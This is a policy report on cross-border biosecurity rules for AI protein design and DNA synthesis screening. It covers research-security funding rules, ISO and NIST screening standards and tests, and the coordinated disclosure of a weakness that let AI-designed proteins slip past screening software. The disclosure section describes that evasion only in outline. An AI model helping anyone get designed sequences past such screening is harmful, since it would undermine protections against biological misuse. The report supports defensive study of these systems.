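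Earlier drafts of the BIOSECURE provisions, which restrict federal grant spending on listed biotechnology companies, named BGI, one of the largest DNA suppliers in China. If the final list includes BGI and the ban covers synthetic DNA, the company could screen every order to NIST's standard and still be unable to sell to federally funded American laboratories. The United States would then have removed its main commercial incentive for BGI to screen orders, and China has no screening rule of its own.

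Market access is thus most useful for large suppliers that want American customers and are allowed to serve them. A law like S. 3741 would increase the number of such customers, and the Biotech Act would add a second large market with a binding rule. Neither would have much effect on a supplier that sells only within a country without rules. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) set a goal for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio that more than 80% of suppliers screen both orders and customers by 2030. By IBBIS's count, reaching that goal would take about 490 more suppliers with identifiable screening. Many of these would be in places where national law or outside help will matter more than the American market.

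## One research project under several countries' rules

This project is invented, but many real ones resemble it. An American university wants to design an enzyme for people with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which the amino acid phenylalanine builds up in the blood and can damage the brain. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds the work from January 2027. A Danish university group helps train the design model and has its own NIH award, linked to the main grant. A Chinese university laboratory, using Chinese funding, measures how well 20,000 variants of a bacterial enzyme break down phenylalanine. A British company receives the model's weights under a confidentiality agreement and will host the finished model on a website. The Americans buy their DNA from an American supplier, and the Danes buy theirs from a German one.

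The enzyme is harmless, and no partner is on a restricted list. The example assumes that American officials name China as a country of concern under the July 2026 policy on high-risk research, as journalists expect, and that the team orders its DNA after the new American screening policy takes full effect in October 2027.

### The project stage by stage

**Training data** causes the most serious problem. The American lead scientist must give NIH the names of the project's key personnel, including foreign collaborators. The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 defines key personnel by what they contribute, paid or not, so the head of the Chinese laboratory would probably count. NIH is not allowed to fund life sciences research that involves work in a country of concern. The policy does not specify what happens if the grant pays for none of that work, so a cautious university would treat the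 whole project as ineligible. Chinese rules are less of an obstacle, because the measurements are of a bacterial enzyme and include no human genetic data.

Suppose the laboratory has already delivered half of its measurements when NIH objects. Journals expect a paper to credit everyone who contributed substantially. According to NIH's *Reminder* (2026) on foreign partners, most foreign co-authorship is a sign of a "foreign component", a significant part of the project that takes place abroad, even if no grant money goes there. The Americans must report such co-authors to NIH as soon as they know of them. Crediting the Chinese scientists would therefore disclose a partnership that the grant cannot support, but using their data without credit would breach publishing ethics. The team could have avoided this conflict only by asking NIH before the measurements began.

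During **model training**, the American and Danish groups adapt an open protein model on university computers. The EU AI Act's research exclusion covers this work, and the model is far below every computation threshold. The groups can almost certainly exchange unpublished weights without an export licence once the American university has checked the item and the recipient. No rule requires anyone to assess what the model can do.

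The overlap between the two countries' rules is administrative. Because the Danish university receives federal life sciences money, it has to comply with the July policy as well as Danish rules, but the policy is inconsistent about which institutions need a review committee. One passage requires a committee of at least five experts only at institutions whose federally funded research could become dangerous gain-of-function work. Another requires one by mid-January 2027 at every institution with any federal life sciences funding. On the second reading, the Danish university would have to set up a committee and run annual training because one of its groups was designing a harmless enzyme.

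At **release**, the American university sends the weights to the British company. The university probably needs no export licence, but the company must make its own checks before passing the file to anyone else. Because the company sells access to customers in the EU, it probably cannot rely on the AI Act's research exclusion, but it probably has no duties as a general-purpose model provider either. Britain has no AI statute, so there is a gap in the rules, and nobody has to test the model before customers use it. NIH might treat the hosting as another foreign component, since its examples include the use of facilities at a foreign site, so the university could have to document where the model runs without having to document what it can do.

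During **design**, the model proposes 5,000 enzymes and the partners choose 96 to make. No American, British or Danish rule requires a safety check at this point, but China's 2023 rules on science ethics might require the Chinese university to review the project. American funding rules exclude the Chinese partner. If the Chinese scientists joined a video call to help choose the 96, the July policy's exemption for computational work might no longer apply, even if the final list were the same.

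**DNA synthesis** is subject to overlapping rules. Each gene has about 1,680 nucleotides, so the American screening policy applies to it. The American group must buy from a certified supplier, and the Danish group apparently must too, because it has its own NIH award. If the German supplier is not on the American list, the Danes will have to import their genes. If it is on the list and the EU has adopted its Biotech Act by then, the supplier will have to meet both American and European screening requirements for the same order. American reporting duties would conflict with European data protection law only if the software flagged the order, which is unlikely for an enzyme from a harmless bacterium.

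**Laboratory testing** takes place at both universities. The American group puts the genes into bacteria under the supervision of its biosafety committee, which follows NIH's guidelines on synthetic DNA. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace these guidelines with a policy that covers all biohazards but has lighter requirements for low-risk research. The lighter requirements would help a project like this one. The Danish group follows EU rules on work with genetically modified microorganisms.

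The rules overlap if NIH also has to confirm that Danish oversight meets American standards. The July policy is also unclear about whether it must. Its summary table limits the assessment to research that could reasonably pose a threat, but a later passage appears to extend a risk-based assessment to all other foreign proposals. The United States also has no single standard for the Danes to meet. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* describes American laboratory oversight as a mixture of federal law, guidance and self-governance that depends on the experiment and the biological agent.

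### Changing one fact at a time

The table shows how the result changes if the university publishes the weights, if the Chinese laboratory leaves the project, or if a private foundation replaces NIH. The last column assumes that the American university has other federal life sciences grants and the Danish university has none.

| Stage | As planned | Weights published | No Chinese laboratory | Private money |
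|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Contradiction | Contradiction | No conflict | No conflict, but the American university must monitor the partnership |
| Model training | Gap and overlap | Gap and overlap | Gap and overlap | Gap |
| Release | Gap, with export checks | Gap, without export checks | Gap, with export checks | Gap, with export checks |
| Design | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| DNA synthesis | Overlap | Overlap | Overlap | Possible gap in the United States |
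| Laboratory testing | Possible overlap | Possible overlap | Possible overlap | No conflict |

**Publishing the weights** ends the export checks on them. The Chinese laboratory could then download the model and use it for its own research, but it still could not contribute measurements to the NIH project. Because publication cannot be undone, it also makes the gap at release more serious.

**Removing the Chinese laboratory** resolves the contradiction but leaves the biological risk the same, because the enzyme and the model's abilities do not depend on who measured the variants. The team would have to repeat the measurements or do without them. If the laboratory had already published its data, the team could probably download and use them. But the scientists would be wary of asking the laboratory how it ran its tests, so errors in the data would be harder to find.

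**Private money** removes the most duties. The Danish university no longer has to comply with the July policy, and its group can buy DNA from any supplier that European law allows. The American university still has to check the project and monitor its foreign research because it has other federal grants. Whether it must use certified DNA suppliers is less clear, because NTI and CITI Program both describe the buyers by the funding they receive and do not say whether the duty covers DNA bought with a foundation's money. An American university with no federal funding would have none of these duties. The July policy only "strongly encouraged" such institutions to oversee the high-risk research it describes, although not doing so may count against them if they later apply for federal funds.

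The gap at the design stage remains in every version. The duties depend on the funder, the partners and the form of release, and hardly at all on what the model can produce. A riskier project could face fewer checks than this one if it had private funding and no foreign partners.

If the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded the project instead, the July policy would still apply, and the university could have additional duties. Under NSF's planned ban on restricted partners, the university would have to certify, when it submitted the proposal, that the senior researchers would comply. It would then be responsible for finding and dealing with any prohibited activity before it spent the money.

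### Evidence on what the friction costs

Research organisations warn that the ban could complicate compliance and discourage partnerships that benefit the United States, according to McKenzie (2026) in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*. This is a forecast by groups that the ban would burden. The ban was still a proposal in early December, and NSF had already softened its original plans.

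The available measurements come from studies that compare research before and after the China Initiative began. The US Justice Department ran this programme of investigations into economic espionage and foreign influence from 2018 to 2022. The studies cover science in general and do not separate protein design from other fields.

Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, studied 6,926 scientists at American institutions who had written at least three papers with Chinese co-authors between 2009 and 2013. They matched these scientists with 13,685 who had worked only with partners in other countries. The two groups did not differ significantly before 2019. Afterwards, the scientists with Chinese co-authors received 17.5% less federal funding a year, relative to the comparison group. Their total funding was 10.8% lower, a difference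 that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. By the end of 2021, 92% of the scientists with Chinese co-authors were still publishing, against 95% of the comparison group.

Many of these scientists moved to new research topics, and those who did lost less money. Changing topic did not protect early-career scientists, scientists of Asian descent (whom the study identified from their names using software) or those in the fields that scientists were leaving at the highest rates, which included particle physics, nanotechnology and electronics. The result may not apply to protein design, where a scientist could perhaps move from one enzyme to another more easily than a physicist could change fields.

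The matching makes this better evidence of cause than a simple comparison over time, because events that affected both groups equally cannot explain the difference. The matching does not rule out events that mainly affected people with Chinese partners, such as China's long border closure during the pandemic. It is also unclear from the funding figures whether agencies rejected more applications or scientists submitted fewer. Li and colleagues cite an earlier survey that found senior scientists had become less likely to apply for federal funding, which suggests that caution accounts for some of the loss. Clearer rules could help scientists who avoid permitted work but would do little for those whose applications agencies reject.

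Publication counts are less alarming. In a draft conference paper, *The Securitization of Science*, Wagner (2026) used the Scopus database to examine China's scientific output from 2018 to 2025. The number of Chinese papers with a foreign co-author rose from roughly 140,000 to 230,000 a year, but their share of all Chinese papers fell from about 23% to 18% because purely domestic research grew even faster. The share fell by only 3 to 6 percentage points in fields with clear military uses, such as computer science and materials science, but by 8 to 24 points in fields such as nursing and psychology, which is the opposite of what we would expect if security rules had caused the decline.

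Wagner concludes that scientists kept their most valuable partnerships but changed how they described them. In a preliminary sample of about 9,000 computer science papers with Chinese authors, security-related words became less common after 2018, while such words became more common in the field worldwide. The change could also reflect a shift in topics. But if Wagner is right, the restrictions may have made sensitive collaborations harder for officials to notice without making them rarer.

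These counts include partners in every country, so they would not show a shift from American to European co-authors. The subject categories are also too broad to isolate protein design, which spans biology, chemistry and computing. The results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, because China's total number of joint papers can grow while individual scientists in the United States lose grants.

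The effects of policy are hard to separate from other causes. *Persistent geographical biases in global scientific collaboration and citations* (2026) found that American and Chinese scientists' tendency to work together was already low and had been falling since 2015, three years before the China Initiative. A researcher who compared only the years before and after 2018 could therefore mistake part of this older trend for an effect of the initiative.

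*Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026), a study of papers in *PLOS ONE*, notes that the decline in 2020 and 2021 coincided with the pandemic. It also suggests that scientists whose first language is not English may now rely less on English-speaking co-authors because AI tools can help them write. It cites Geng, Wu and Chen (2025), who found that US-China co-authorship fell substantially in connection with the China Initiative and that the effects spread to other Western countries.

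Together, the studies make it likely that the pressure on links with China caused some American scientists to lose funding and reduced US-China co-authorship, though by an uncertain amount. They provide very little evidence about most of the difficulties in the invented project. None measured the burden of satisfying both American and Danish oversight, waiting for a certified DNA supplier or losing access to a partner's data. Their data also predate the July 2026 policy.

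Researchers could use NIH's May 2025 halt to new foreign subawards, which applied to partners in all countries, including close allies, to measure some of these burdens. They could compare how long similar projects with and without foreign partners took to start, before and after that date. This would reveal delays much sooner than publication counts, which lag behind the work by years. For protein design itself, the closest figure is Epoch AI's count of the share of recent biological AI models that came from international collaborations, which can't show a trend until someone repeats it.

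## Technical standards and mutual recognition

The German supplier in the enzyme project may have to satisfy both American and European screening rules for the same gene. A technical standard, a written specification that experts have agreed on, could remove much of this duplication. If both governments based their rules on one standard and accepted the same test results, the supplier would have to prove only once that its screening works.

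### How a standard becomes a common rule

Most international standards start in a committee. The members of ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, are national standards bodies, which can send experts to help draft standards in the fields that interest them. The members then vote on the drafts. Because committees seek consensus, they often settle disagreements with loose wording that each country can interpret in its own way. The experts' employers usually pay for their time, which favours large companies and rich countries.

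The standard also needs a test method, so that two laboratories checking the same product get the same result. Inspectors cannot measure compliance with a standard that only tells suppliers to screen carefully.

The next step is conformity assessment, the testing or auditing that shows a product or organisation meets the standard. Suppliers can assess themselves, as American DNA suppliers did under the 2024 framework, but customers have little reason to trust the result. Outside assessors are more credible unless the companies they assess choose and pay them, because lenient assessors may then win more business. Many countries have accreditation bodies that check assessors' competence and independence.

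A standard is voluntary until a government or large buyer cites it in a law, licence or contract. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, formally recognised one of ISO's laboratory standards because it was "scientifically sound and does not conflict with regulations or FDA guidance". Regulation through standards fails if no rule cites them, or if a law still cites an old edition after the science has changed.

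The last step is mutual recognition, in which countries accept each other's tests, certificates or approvals as their own. Each country must trust the other's assessors, but their rules need not be identical. In 1998 the United States and the EU agreed to recognise each other's inspections of drug factories, but that part of their agreement never fully took effect. They replaced it in 2017, assessed each other's inspection authorities one by one, and now rely on each other's inspections for many medicines.

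### What the screening standards require

ISO 20688-2 (*Biotechnology — Nucleic acid synthesis — Part 2*, 2024) covers the production and quality of synthetic double-stranded DNA and includes a short section on screening. Zakaria and colleagues call it the first globally negotiated technical standard to specify screening requirements, but most of its wording on screening is weaker than a requirement.

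In ISO's usage, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. Under ISO 20688-2, DNA producers "should" screen orders longer than 50 base pairs (pairs of DNA letters), "or in accordance with regional guidelines", so a supplier that doesn't screen breaches no requirement. The requirements mostly apply after screening finds a match. The supplier must then investigate further or reject the order, and must obtain a written description of the intended use if the DNA comes from a regulated pathogen or toxin.

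*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, a law article, describes the ISO standard as obliging suppliers to have a biorisk management system that includes sequence and customer screening. The standard itself requires a documented process for assessing biosafety and biosecurity risks, but it only suggests that a producer "can" set up a biorisk management system. Auditors could also disagree about whether such a system is required.

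The standard's definition of a sequence of concern is also loose. It covers sequences of at least 50 base pairs that "either encode for biological functions or directly endow or enhance toxicity or pathogenicity". Almost every gene encodes some biological function, so on a literal reading the definition includes the gene for the project's harmless enzyme. The screening section sets no test or pass mark.

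A proposed third part, ISO's *Biotechnology — Nucleic acid synthesis — Part 3* (2026), would explain how to put the screening section into practice. It would extend to RNA, single-stranded DNA and benchtop synthesizers, and cover customer checks, record-keeping and audits. It would not define a binding list of sequences or prescribe particular software. ISO received the proposal in June 2026, and its projects often take about three years. NSTM-6, the American screening policy of November 2026, requires NIST, the US standards institute, to have its own screening standards working by October 2027. The American standards will therefore probably come first, and ISO's members will have to decide whether to build on them or depart from them.

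The industry's own standard, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium's screening protocol, was introduced in 2009, a year before the first US guidance. The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* explains that the two differed from the start: the federal method automatically classified an order by its single closest match, while the consortium required a person to assess the full list of matches. The federal method had clearer criteria, but the consortium's allowed more judgement.

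Customer checks have converged more. Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, found that guidance from 2024 and 2025 agreed on five practices:

- stricter screening for orders that contain sequences of concern;
- identity checks on every customer;
- checks that customers ordering sequences of concern are legitimate;
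- checks that their intended use is legitimate;
- checks on resellers and others who pass the DNA on.

The difficulty is deciding how much evidence is enough. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) has been developing standard customer forms to make those decisions more consistent. It also runs a consortium on screening standards and maintains the free screening tool that small suppliers can use.

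*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* concludes that no binding global standard requires all suppliers to apply the same checks on sequences and customers.

### Who decides what counts as a sequence of concern

Lists of dangerous organisms are not enough for a supplier to determine which sequences require extra checks, because many genes in a dangerous bacterium are harmless and some harmful genes come from unlisted organisms. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (Beal and Alexanian, 2025) explains that a cautious supplier may therefore lose legitimate customers, while a permissive one may face penalties if officials later disagree with its judgement. This gives suppliers a reason to oppose strict enforcement until they have clear guidance.

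In 2006, an American advisory board asked the government to clarify which genetic elements its export controls covered. Beal and Alexanian knew of no government effort in the United States, Britain or the EU to build a full database of such elements. France made a partial list in 2023, naming specific bacterial genes that require a licence.

Suppliers, software developers, scientists and officials have since formed the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, which Beal and Alexanian led at the time of their article. It sorts sequences into those that screeners should flag, those they should not, and those on which there is no agreement. In earlier work by an industry group, members agreed on 76.4% of the test sequences, disagreed on 5.1%, and judged the remaining 18.5% too poorly studied to classify. Regulators can enforce a standard on the agreed sequences now and leave the others out of the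 pass mark, so that no supplier fails because of sequences that experts have not agreed how to classify.

The consortium has since made progress on the disputed cases. Alexanian and Beal report in *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* that new written criteria reduced the number of disputed test sequences by 44.3% for controlled viruses, but only 10.7% across all the test sets. The criteria so far concentrate on viruses that could cause a human pandemic, controlled toxins and some common low-risk genes, so agreement on other sequences may come more slowly.

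Suppliers have a conflict of interest if they write the rules that decide how much checking they must do. Beal and Alexanian reply that security officials find it easier to call a sequence dangerous than to declare it safe, whereas companies have a commercial reason to identify harmless ones. Suppliers also sell in many countries, so an industry standard may be easier to adopt across borders than a national one. These are good reasons for industry to prepare the list of harmless sequences, but not to make the final decision, because suppliers don't bear the harm of an epidemic.

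Under NSTM-6, NIST will maintain both the list and the algorithm that determines what goes on it. This gives American suppliers a clear authority. Other governments may be reluctant to let an American agency decide what their scientists can buy without extra checks. They could accept the agreed core of the list and add their own sequences, if they published the additions in a form the same software could use.

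Screening lists can miss newly designed proteins, and *Beyond Sequence Similarity* (Able, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) argues for screening sequences by what they do. The paper acknowledges that the field still lacks standard definitions of harmful functions, a system for evaluating such screening and enough experimental data on the functions. Suppliers may therefore give a protein design team inconsistent decisions even after they agree on how to handle ordinary cases.

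### How NIST tests screening tools

Beal, Carter and colleagues (2022), in *Workshop Report*, noted that there were no shared materials or methods for checking a screening tool. Four software developers then built a prototype test set, which *Progress Prospects on a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes. They screened the same sequences from three groups of controlled organisms, compared their results and discussed the conflicts. Even after this discussion, it was often unclear how the regulations applied to a particular sequence.

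NIST then sent its own test set to developers without the answers. In *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, every tool caught more than 95% of the sequences of concern and labelled more than 97% of all sequences correctly. Most disagreements involved a single tool and came from differences in definitions or methods. This agreement on basic cases is encouraging for a common standard, but the study was not designed to measure performance on the hardest cases.

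Since August 2025, NIST has run the test monthly through three partners: IBBIS, the American research organisation MITRE, and SecureDNA, a Swiss provider of screening software. According to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*, each monthly set contains 1,000 sequences, of which 200 are of concern, 200 are harmless and 600 do not count towards the score. A supplier labels each one "flag" or "no flag" and returns the answers to the partner, which scores them and sends NIST anonymous results.

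To pass, a supplier must catch more than 95% of the sequences of concern and label more than 75% of all sequences correctly. In July 2026 the median supplier caught 96.75% and labeled 97.88% correctly. These medians don't show how the weakest suppliers performed, and suppliers that take a voluntary test are probably better than average.

The pass mark allows few misses but many false alarms. Assuming NIST calculates accuracy from the 400 graded sequences, a tool that caught all 200 sequences of concern could wrongly flag 99 of the 200 harmless ones and still pass. A tool that catches 94% of sequences of concern in the long run would still score above 95% by chance in about 23% of tests of this size. Repeating the test every month makes a lucky pass less important, provided the verdict depends on several results.

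Labelling sequences is only part of screening, so NIST has also studied how suppliers handle real orders. It placed twelve orders for DNA containing pieces of viral genomes, which it uses to make reference materials for diagnostic tests. Suppliers followed up on nine before providing the DNA and processed the other three without questions. Those three are hard to interpret, because the supplier might not have screened the order, or might have judged the sequence safe or recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. The earlier trial with a fictitious customer was a harder test of customer checks, and its much worse result shows that a high software score is not enough to certify a supplier.

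NIST must now turn its baseline test into the formal verification that NSTM-6 requires. It is already revising the test set to use sequences of 50 base pairs, down from 200, to match the new minimum length.

### Why countries need the same test

In a hypothetical example, Tool A misses 2% of sequences of concern and wrongly flags 20% of harmless ones, while Tool B misses 12% and wrongly flags 1%.

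Country X tests each tool on 200 sequences of concern and 200 harmless ones. As in the NIST test, a tool must catch more than 95% of the sequences of concern and label more than 75% of all the sequences correctly. Country Y uses 100 sequences of concern and 900 harmless ones, and requires only that a tool label more than 95% of all the sequences correctly.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Country X: sequences of concern caught | 196 of 200 (98%) | 176 of 200 (88%) |
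| Country X: correct labels overall | 356 of 400 (89%) | 374 of 400 (93.5%) |
| Country X: result | Pass | Fail |
| Country Y: correct labels overall | 818 of 1,000 (81.8%) | 979 of 1,000 (97.9%) |
| Country Y: result | Fail | Pass |

Each tool passes in one country and fails in the other. The reason is that overall accuracy depends on the mixture of sequences in the test:

accuracy = (share of concern × proportion caught) + (share harmless × proportion cleared)

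In Country Y, a tenth of the sequences are of concern, so Tool B's misses lower its score by only 1.2 percentage points. A tool that never flagged anything would score 90%.

Suppose the two countries recognise each other's certificates without comparing the tests, and that 100 out of 100,000 orders contain a sequence of concern. Tool A would miss 2 of them and raise 19,980 false alarms, while Tool B would miss 12 and raise 999. Both tools would carry a valid certificate in both countries, but a supplier would have a strong commercial reason to choose Tool B because it needs about one-eighteenth as many human reviews.

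With a shared test set, both countries would run the tools on the same sequences and publish the two error rates separately. They could still choose different pass marks. Country X could accept a certificate from Country Y without repeating the test if the tool's results also met X's limit on misses.

### Accepting another country's certificate

Software is the easiest part of screening to recognise across borders, because the same version should give the same result in every country. Once the Biotech Act becomes law, the EU could accept NIST's test results for a screening program under it, and the United States could accept results from a European testing centre that used the same test set. NIST and the EU would need to agree on how to report errors, how often to repeat the test and which software updates require a new one.

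Customer checks are harder because they depend on local records, languages and institutions. A European inspector can judge better than an American one whether a small Polish biotechnology company is genuine. Each country could therefore inspect its own suppliers' customer checks, and the others could accept the findings after observing some of the inspections. The United States and the EU took this approach to inspecting drug factories. Rules on reporting flagged orders would probably remain national, since they involve police and data protection law.

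The assessors also do not have to be government employees. *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, proposed that private bodies compete to provide the most rigorous and efficient evaluations, with a federal agency coordinating trial orders to verify compliance. Competition could reduce prices and shorten waiting times, but assessors might also compete by being lenient. A public agency would reduce that risk by setting the test and choosing the assessor.

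Mutual recognition would let the supplier in the enzyme project use one verified screener and undergo one inspection for both markets, although it would still have two sets of reporting duties. Mutual recognition would do less for a supplier in a country with no screening authority, because no one there could issue a certificate for other countries to recognise.

### Secrecy, cost, representation and money

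A test set cannot be fully public, because suppliers could adjust their software to recognise the test sequences without improving it in general, and because a curated collection of dangerous sequences could itself be hazardous. But a secret test is hard for outsiders to check, and a supplier that fails may not learn why. *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), based on workshops the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) held with NIST's support, describes conflicting views on this trade-off for databases of sequences of concern.

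NIST partly meets the objection by using intermediaries. Suppliers can take the test and receive a score, and their feedback helps NIST remove sequences that turn out to be harmless from later sets. NIST also leaves disputed sequences out of the score, so suppliers don't lose marks on them. Secrecy is harder between governments, since the United States may not want to share a full test set with a rival. A neutral organisation such as IBBIS could hold the set and return only the scores.

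A related question is how much of the results to publish. Monrad and colleagues want policies to preserve enough uncertainty that a malicious buyer cannot easily work out which suppliers might let an order through. But customers and foreign regulators need to know which certificates to trust. A reasonable compromise is to publish the test method and the names of suppliers that pass, and share detailed scores only with regulators.

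Small suppliers object to the expense, because software, audits and staff training cost about the same whether a company fills a hundred orders a year or a hundred thousand. Free tools and shared screening services reduce this burden. A common standard would also help, since Zakaria and colleagues note that suppliers without biosecurity expertise struggle to know where to start among several overlapping frameworks. Mutual recognition would spare exporters repeated audits. Governments that want universal screening could subsidise the remaining cost.

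Poorer countries have had little influence on these standards. ISO gives each member body the right to take part, but experts from a small country may be unable to attend years of meetings. *Defining dangerous DNA with the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium (SBRC)*, the risk consortium's funding appeal on Manifund, mentions existing members in China and Latin America and plans to expand beyond the EU and North America. A test set that reflects only the concerns of rich countries could flag routine work on a disease common in Africa or South Asia, and delay the people who most need to study it.

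IndiaBioscience reports that EBRC and the Indian Institute of Science held a workshop in Bengaluru in February 2026 on international best practices for screening. Supporters of the current process can cite this as evidence of wider consultation, but workshops, though useful, don't give participants a vote on the list. Paying for experts from poorer countries to join the drafting groups, and including their laboratories when testing a new set, would give those countries more influence at modest cost.

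Funding may be the weakest point in the American system. NIST's duties under NSTM-6 depend on available funding, so a budget shortfall would also affect foreign governments that rely on its certificates. The partners that already run the monthly tests could continue some of the work, in line with EBRC's recommendation that a trusted third party administer the assessments, but some of them depend on donations. According to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, a bipartisan bill, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, would direct NIST's work on standards. An instruction from Congress does not guarantee a budget, however. NIST could charge suppliers for testing, but this might discourage small ones. A second testing centre in Europe or Asia that used the same methods would make the system less dependent on NIST and give the United States foreign results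 to recognise in return.

### Standards for AI models

Standards for AI models are less developed, and few of them concern biology. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are writing standards to support the EU AI Act. If the European Commission cites a standard in the EU's Official Journal, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal duties the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The two bodies missed their original 2025 deadline, and the Commission gave the lack of standards as one reason for postponing the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

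These standards deal mainly with high-risk systems. For general-purpose models, a code of practice published in July 2025 serves until standards are ready. Its safety chapter requires signatories to assess biological risks, but only for models with systemic risk. The standards and the code are therefore unlikely to cover protein design models.

Governments have also tried to develop common tests. In November 2024 the United States launched an international network of government AI institutes with Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. Members later renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member, although it is one of the two largest producers of biological AI models.

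In their first joint exercise, the institutes tested the same language model on general knowledge, accuracy and performance in several languages, and found that small differences in method could change the scores. A second exercise compared safety in ten languages, and a third, in 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, cybersecurity risks and leaks of sensitive information. None of the three covered protein design models, but differences in method could change their scores too. Institutes should expect at least as much difficulty getting consistent results from tests that also depend on laboratory work.

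No government or standards body has yet adopted an evaluation for deciding whether a protein design model is safe to release. RAND's index compares tools, but it is a research assessment and doesn't provide a test that developers could repeat or a certificate that regulators could recognise. Developers therefore have no agreed way to prove to authorities in Washington, Brussels and Beijing that a model is safe.

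NIST did some of the groundwork with Microsoft and the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience by measuring AI-designed versions of safe proteins that stood in for hazardous ones. A design's predicted structure could be similar to the original protein's even if the design didn't keep its function. A computer-only evaluation could therefore overestimate what a model can do, so a credible test would need some laboratory measurements.

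In a larger study with Harvard Medical School and the Align Foundation, NIST measured the activity of more than 30,000 enzyme variants from seven generative models. Models based on protein structure did best overall. Another project, with the protein design company Profluent Bio, measured about 40,000 variants in just over two months. A two-month delay would be tolerable before the release of a major model, but long for a university group that updates its model several times a year.

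These projects measure how well a model designs working enzymes, which is the ability most users want. A safety evaluation would also have to define which abilities are dangerous, find harmless stand-ins for them and set a threshold for further review. Governments are likely to disagree about the threshold, but they could develop the measurements first. Laboratories in several countries could make the same set of harmless designs, measure them independently and compare the results. If the results agreed, governments would have a common test method before they had to decide which models needed testing.

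## Reporting vulnerabilities, suspicious orders and AI incidents across borders

Tests such as NIST's measure safeguards at fixed intervals, but problems also turn up between tests, and the person who notices one may live in a different country from the people who can deal with it. A scientist who finds a weakness in screening software needs to tell the software's makers, who can repair it. A supplier that receives a suspicious DNA order needs to tell the police where the customer lives. A developer who learns that an AI model has caused harm or has a dangerous capability should tell whoever can restrict the model or prepare for its effects.

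Few of these reporting routes work reliably across borders. Participants in an expert discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), a policy research group, described the split of responsibilities among agencies, jurisdictions and companies as a persistent problem. They wanted lasting channels for governments and the private sector to share information.

### A weakness in screening software

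A Microsoft-led team found a weakness in the software that suppliers use to screen DNA orders (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, *Science*). The team handled it by coordinated disclosure, which means privately telling those who can fix a weakness and publishing only after they have had time to act.

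Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann made the discovery in autumn 2023, while preparing for a workshop on AI safety at the University of Washington. They first contacted the chief executives and chief scientists of DNA suppliers. Microsoft Research's *The Paraphrase Project* names two suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, while The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports four. Horvitz and Wittmann then showed a paper to a few trusted contacts, some of them in government. According to The Tech, the White House biosecurity official Greg McKelvey read it at the workshop and advised them not to distribute it.

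Microsoft's security staff suggested following the example of the computer emergency response teams that handle newly found software flaws. Horvitz and Wittmann brought in makers of screening software, and the group had to decide whom else it could safely tell. It reasoned that it could include anyone with the skill and tools to reproduce the finding within a few hours. This was sensible, because keeping the secret from such people would have gained little. But the group could only include people it knew about, and all but two of the contributors worked for American organisations. The other two were a researcher at the University of Birmingham in Britain and one at IBBIS in Geneva.

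Wittmann recalled in a Microsoft Research podcast that the first repair reached all the major screening platforms within a week or two. The group then tested the repair on a wider set of cases. Around July 2024, it informed every member of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and explained where to get the updated software. By then the work had been confidential for ten months. The group posted a preprint in December 2024 and published the *Science* paper in October 2025.

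The consortium has more than 40 members in ten countries, including China, so the news presumably reached Chinese suppliers that an American government channel would have left out. But IBBIS knows of more than 700 suppliers, and those outside the consortium got the repair only if they used an updated tool or heard about it some other way. The consortium's members hold most of the world's capacity, so the repair probably protected most orders, though probably not most suppliers.

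### Deciding what to publish

Deciding what to say about the software took the researchers much longer than repairing it. Wittmann estimated that the decision took between a year and a half and nearly two years. The researchers consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organisations and policy experts, who gave contradictory advice. Some wanted full publication so that others could check the work and build better defences, while some thought that publishing details would help people who wanted to cause harm. The researchers submitted a paper without the most sensitive material, and the journal's reviewers asked to see some of what was left out.

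Microsoft Research's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the solution as managed access, in which the authors sorted their data and code into tiers by potential hazard and gave the restricted tiers to IBBIS. Scientists requesting them must state their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a duty of confidentiality. Rejected applicants are told why and can contest the reasons. The arrangement also provides for releasing material once it is no longer hazardous, and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the work indefinitely.

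*Science* accepted this arrangement, which Horvitz believes is a first for a leading journal. The arrangement also let the authors publish more than they had in the preprint, because they considered whether publishing each item would add to what someone could already do. Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS reports that protein designers found the evidence more convincing than that in earlier papers on AI and biosecurity, which contained little data.

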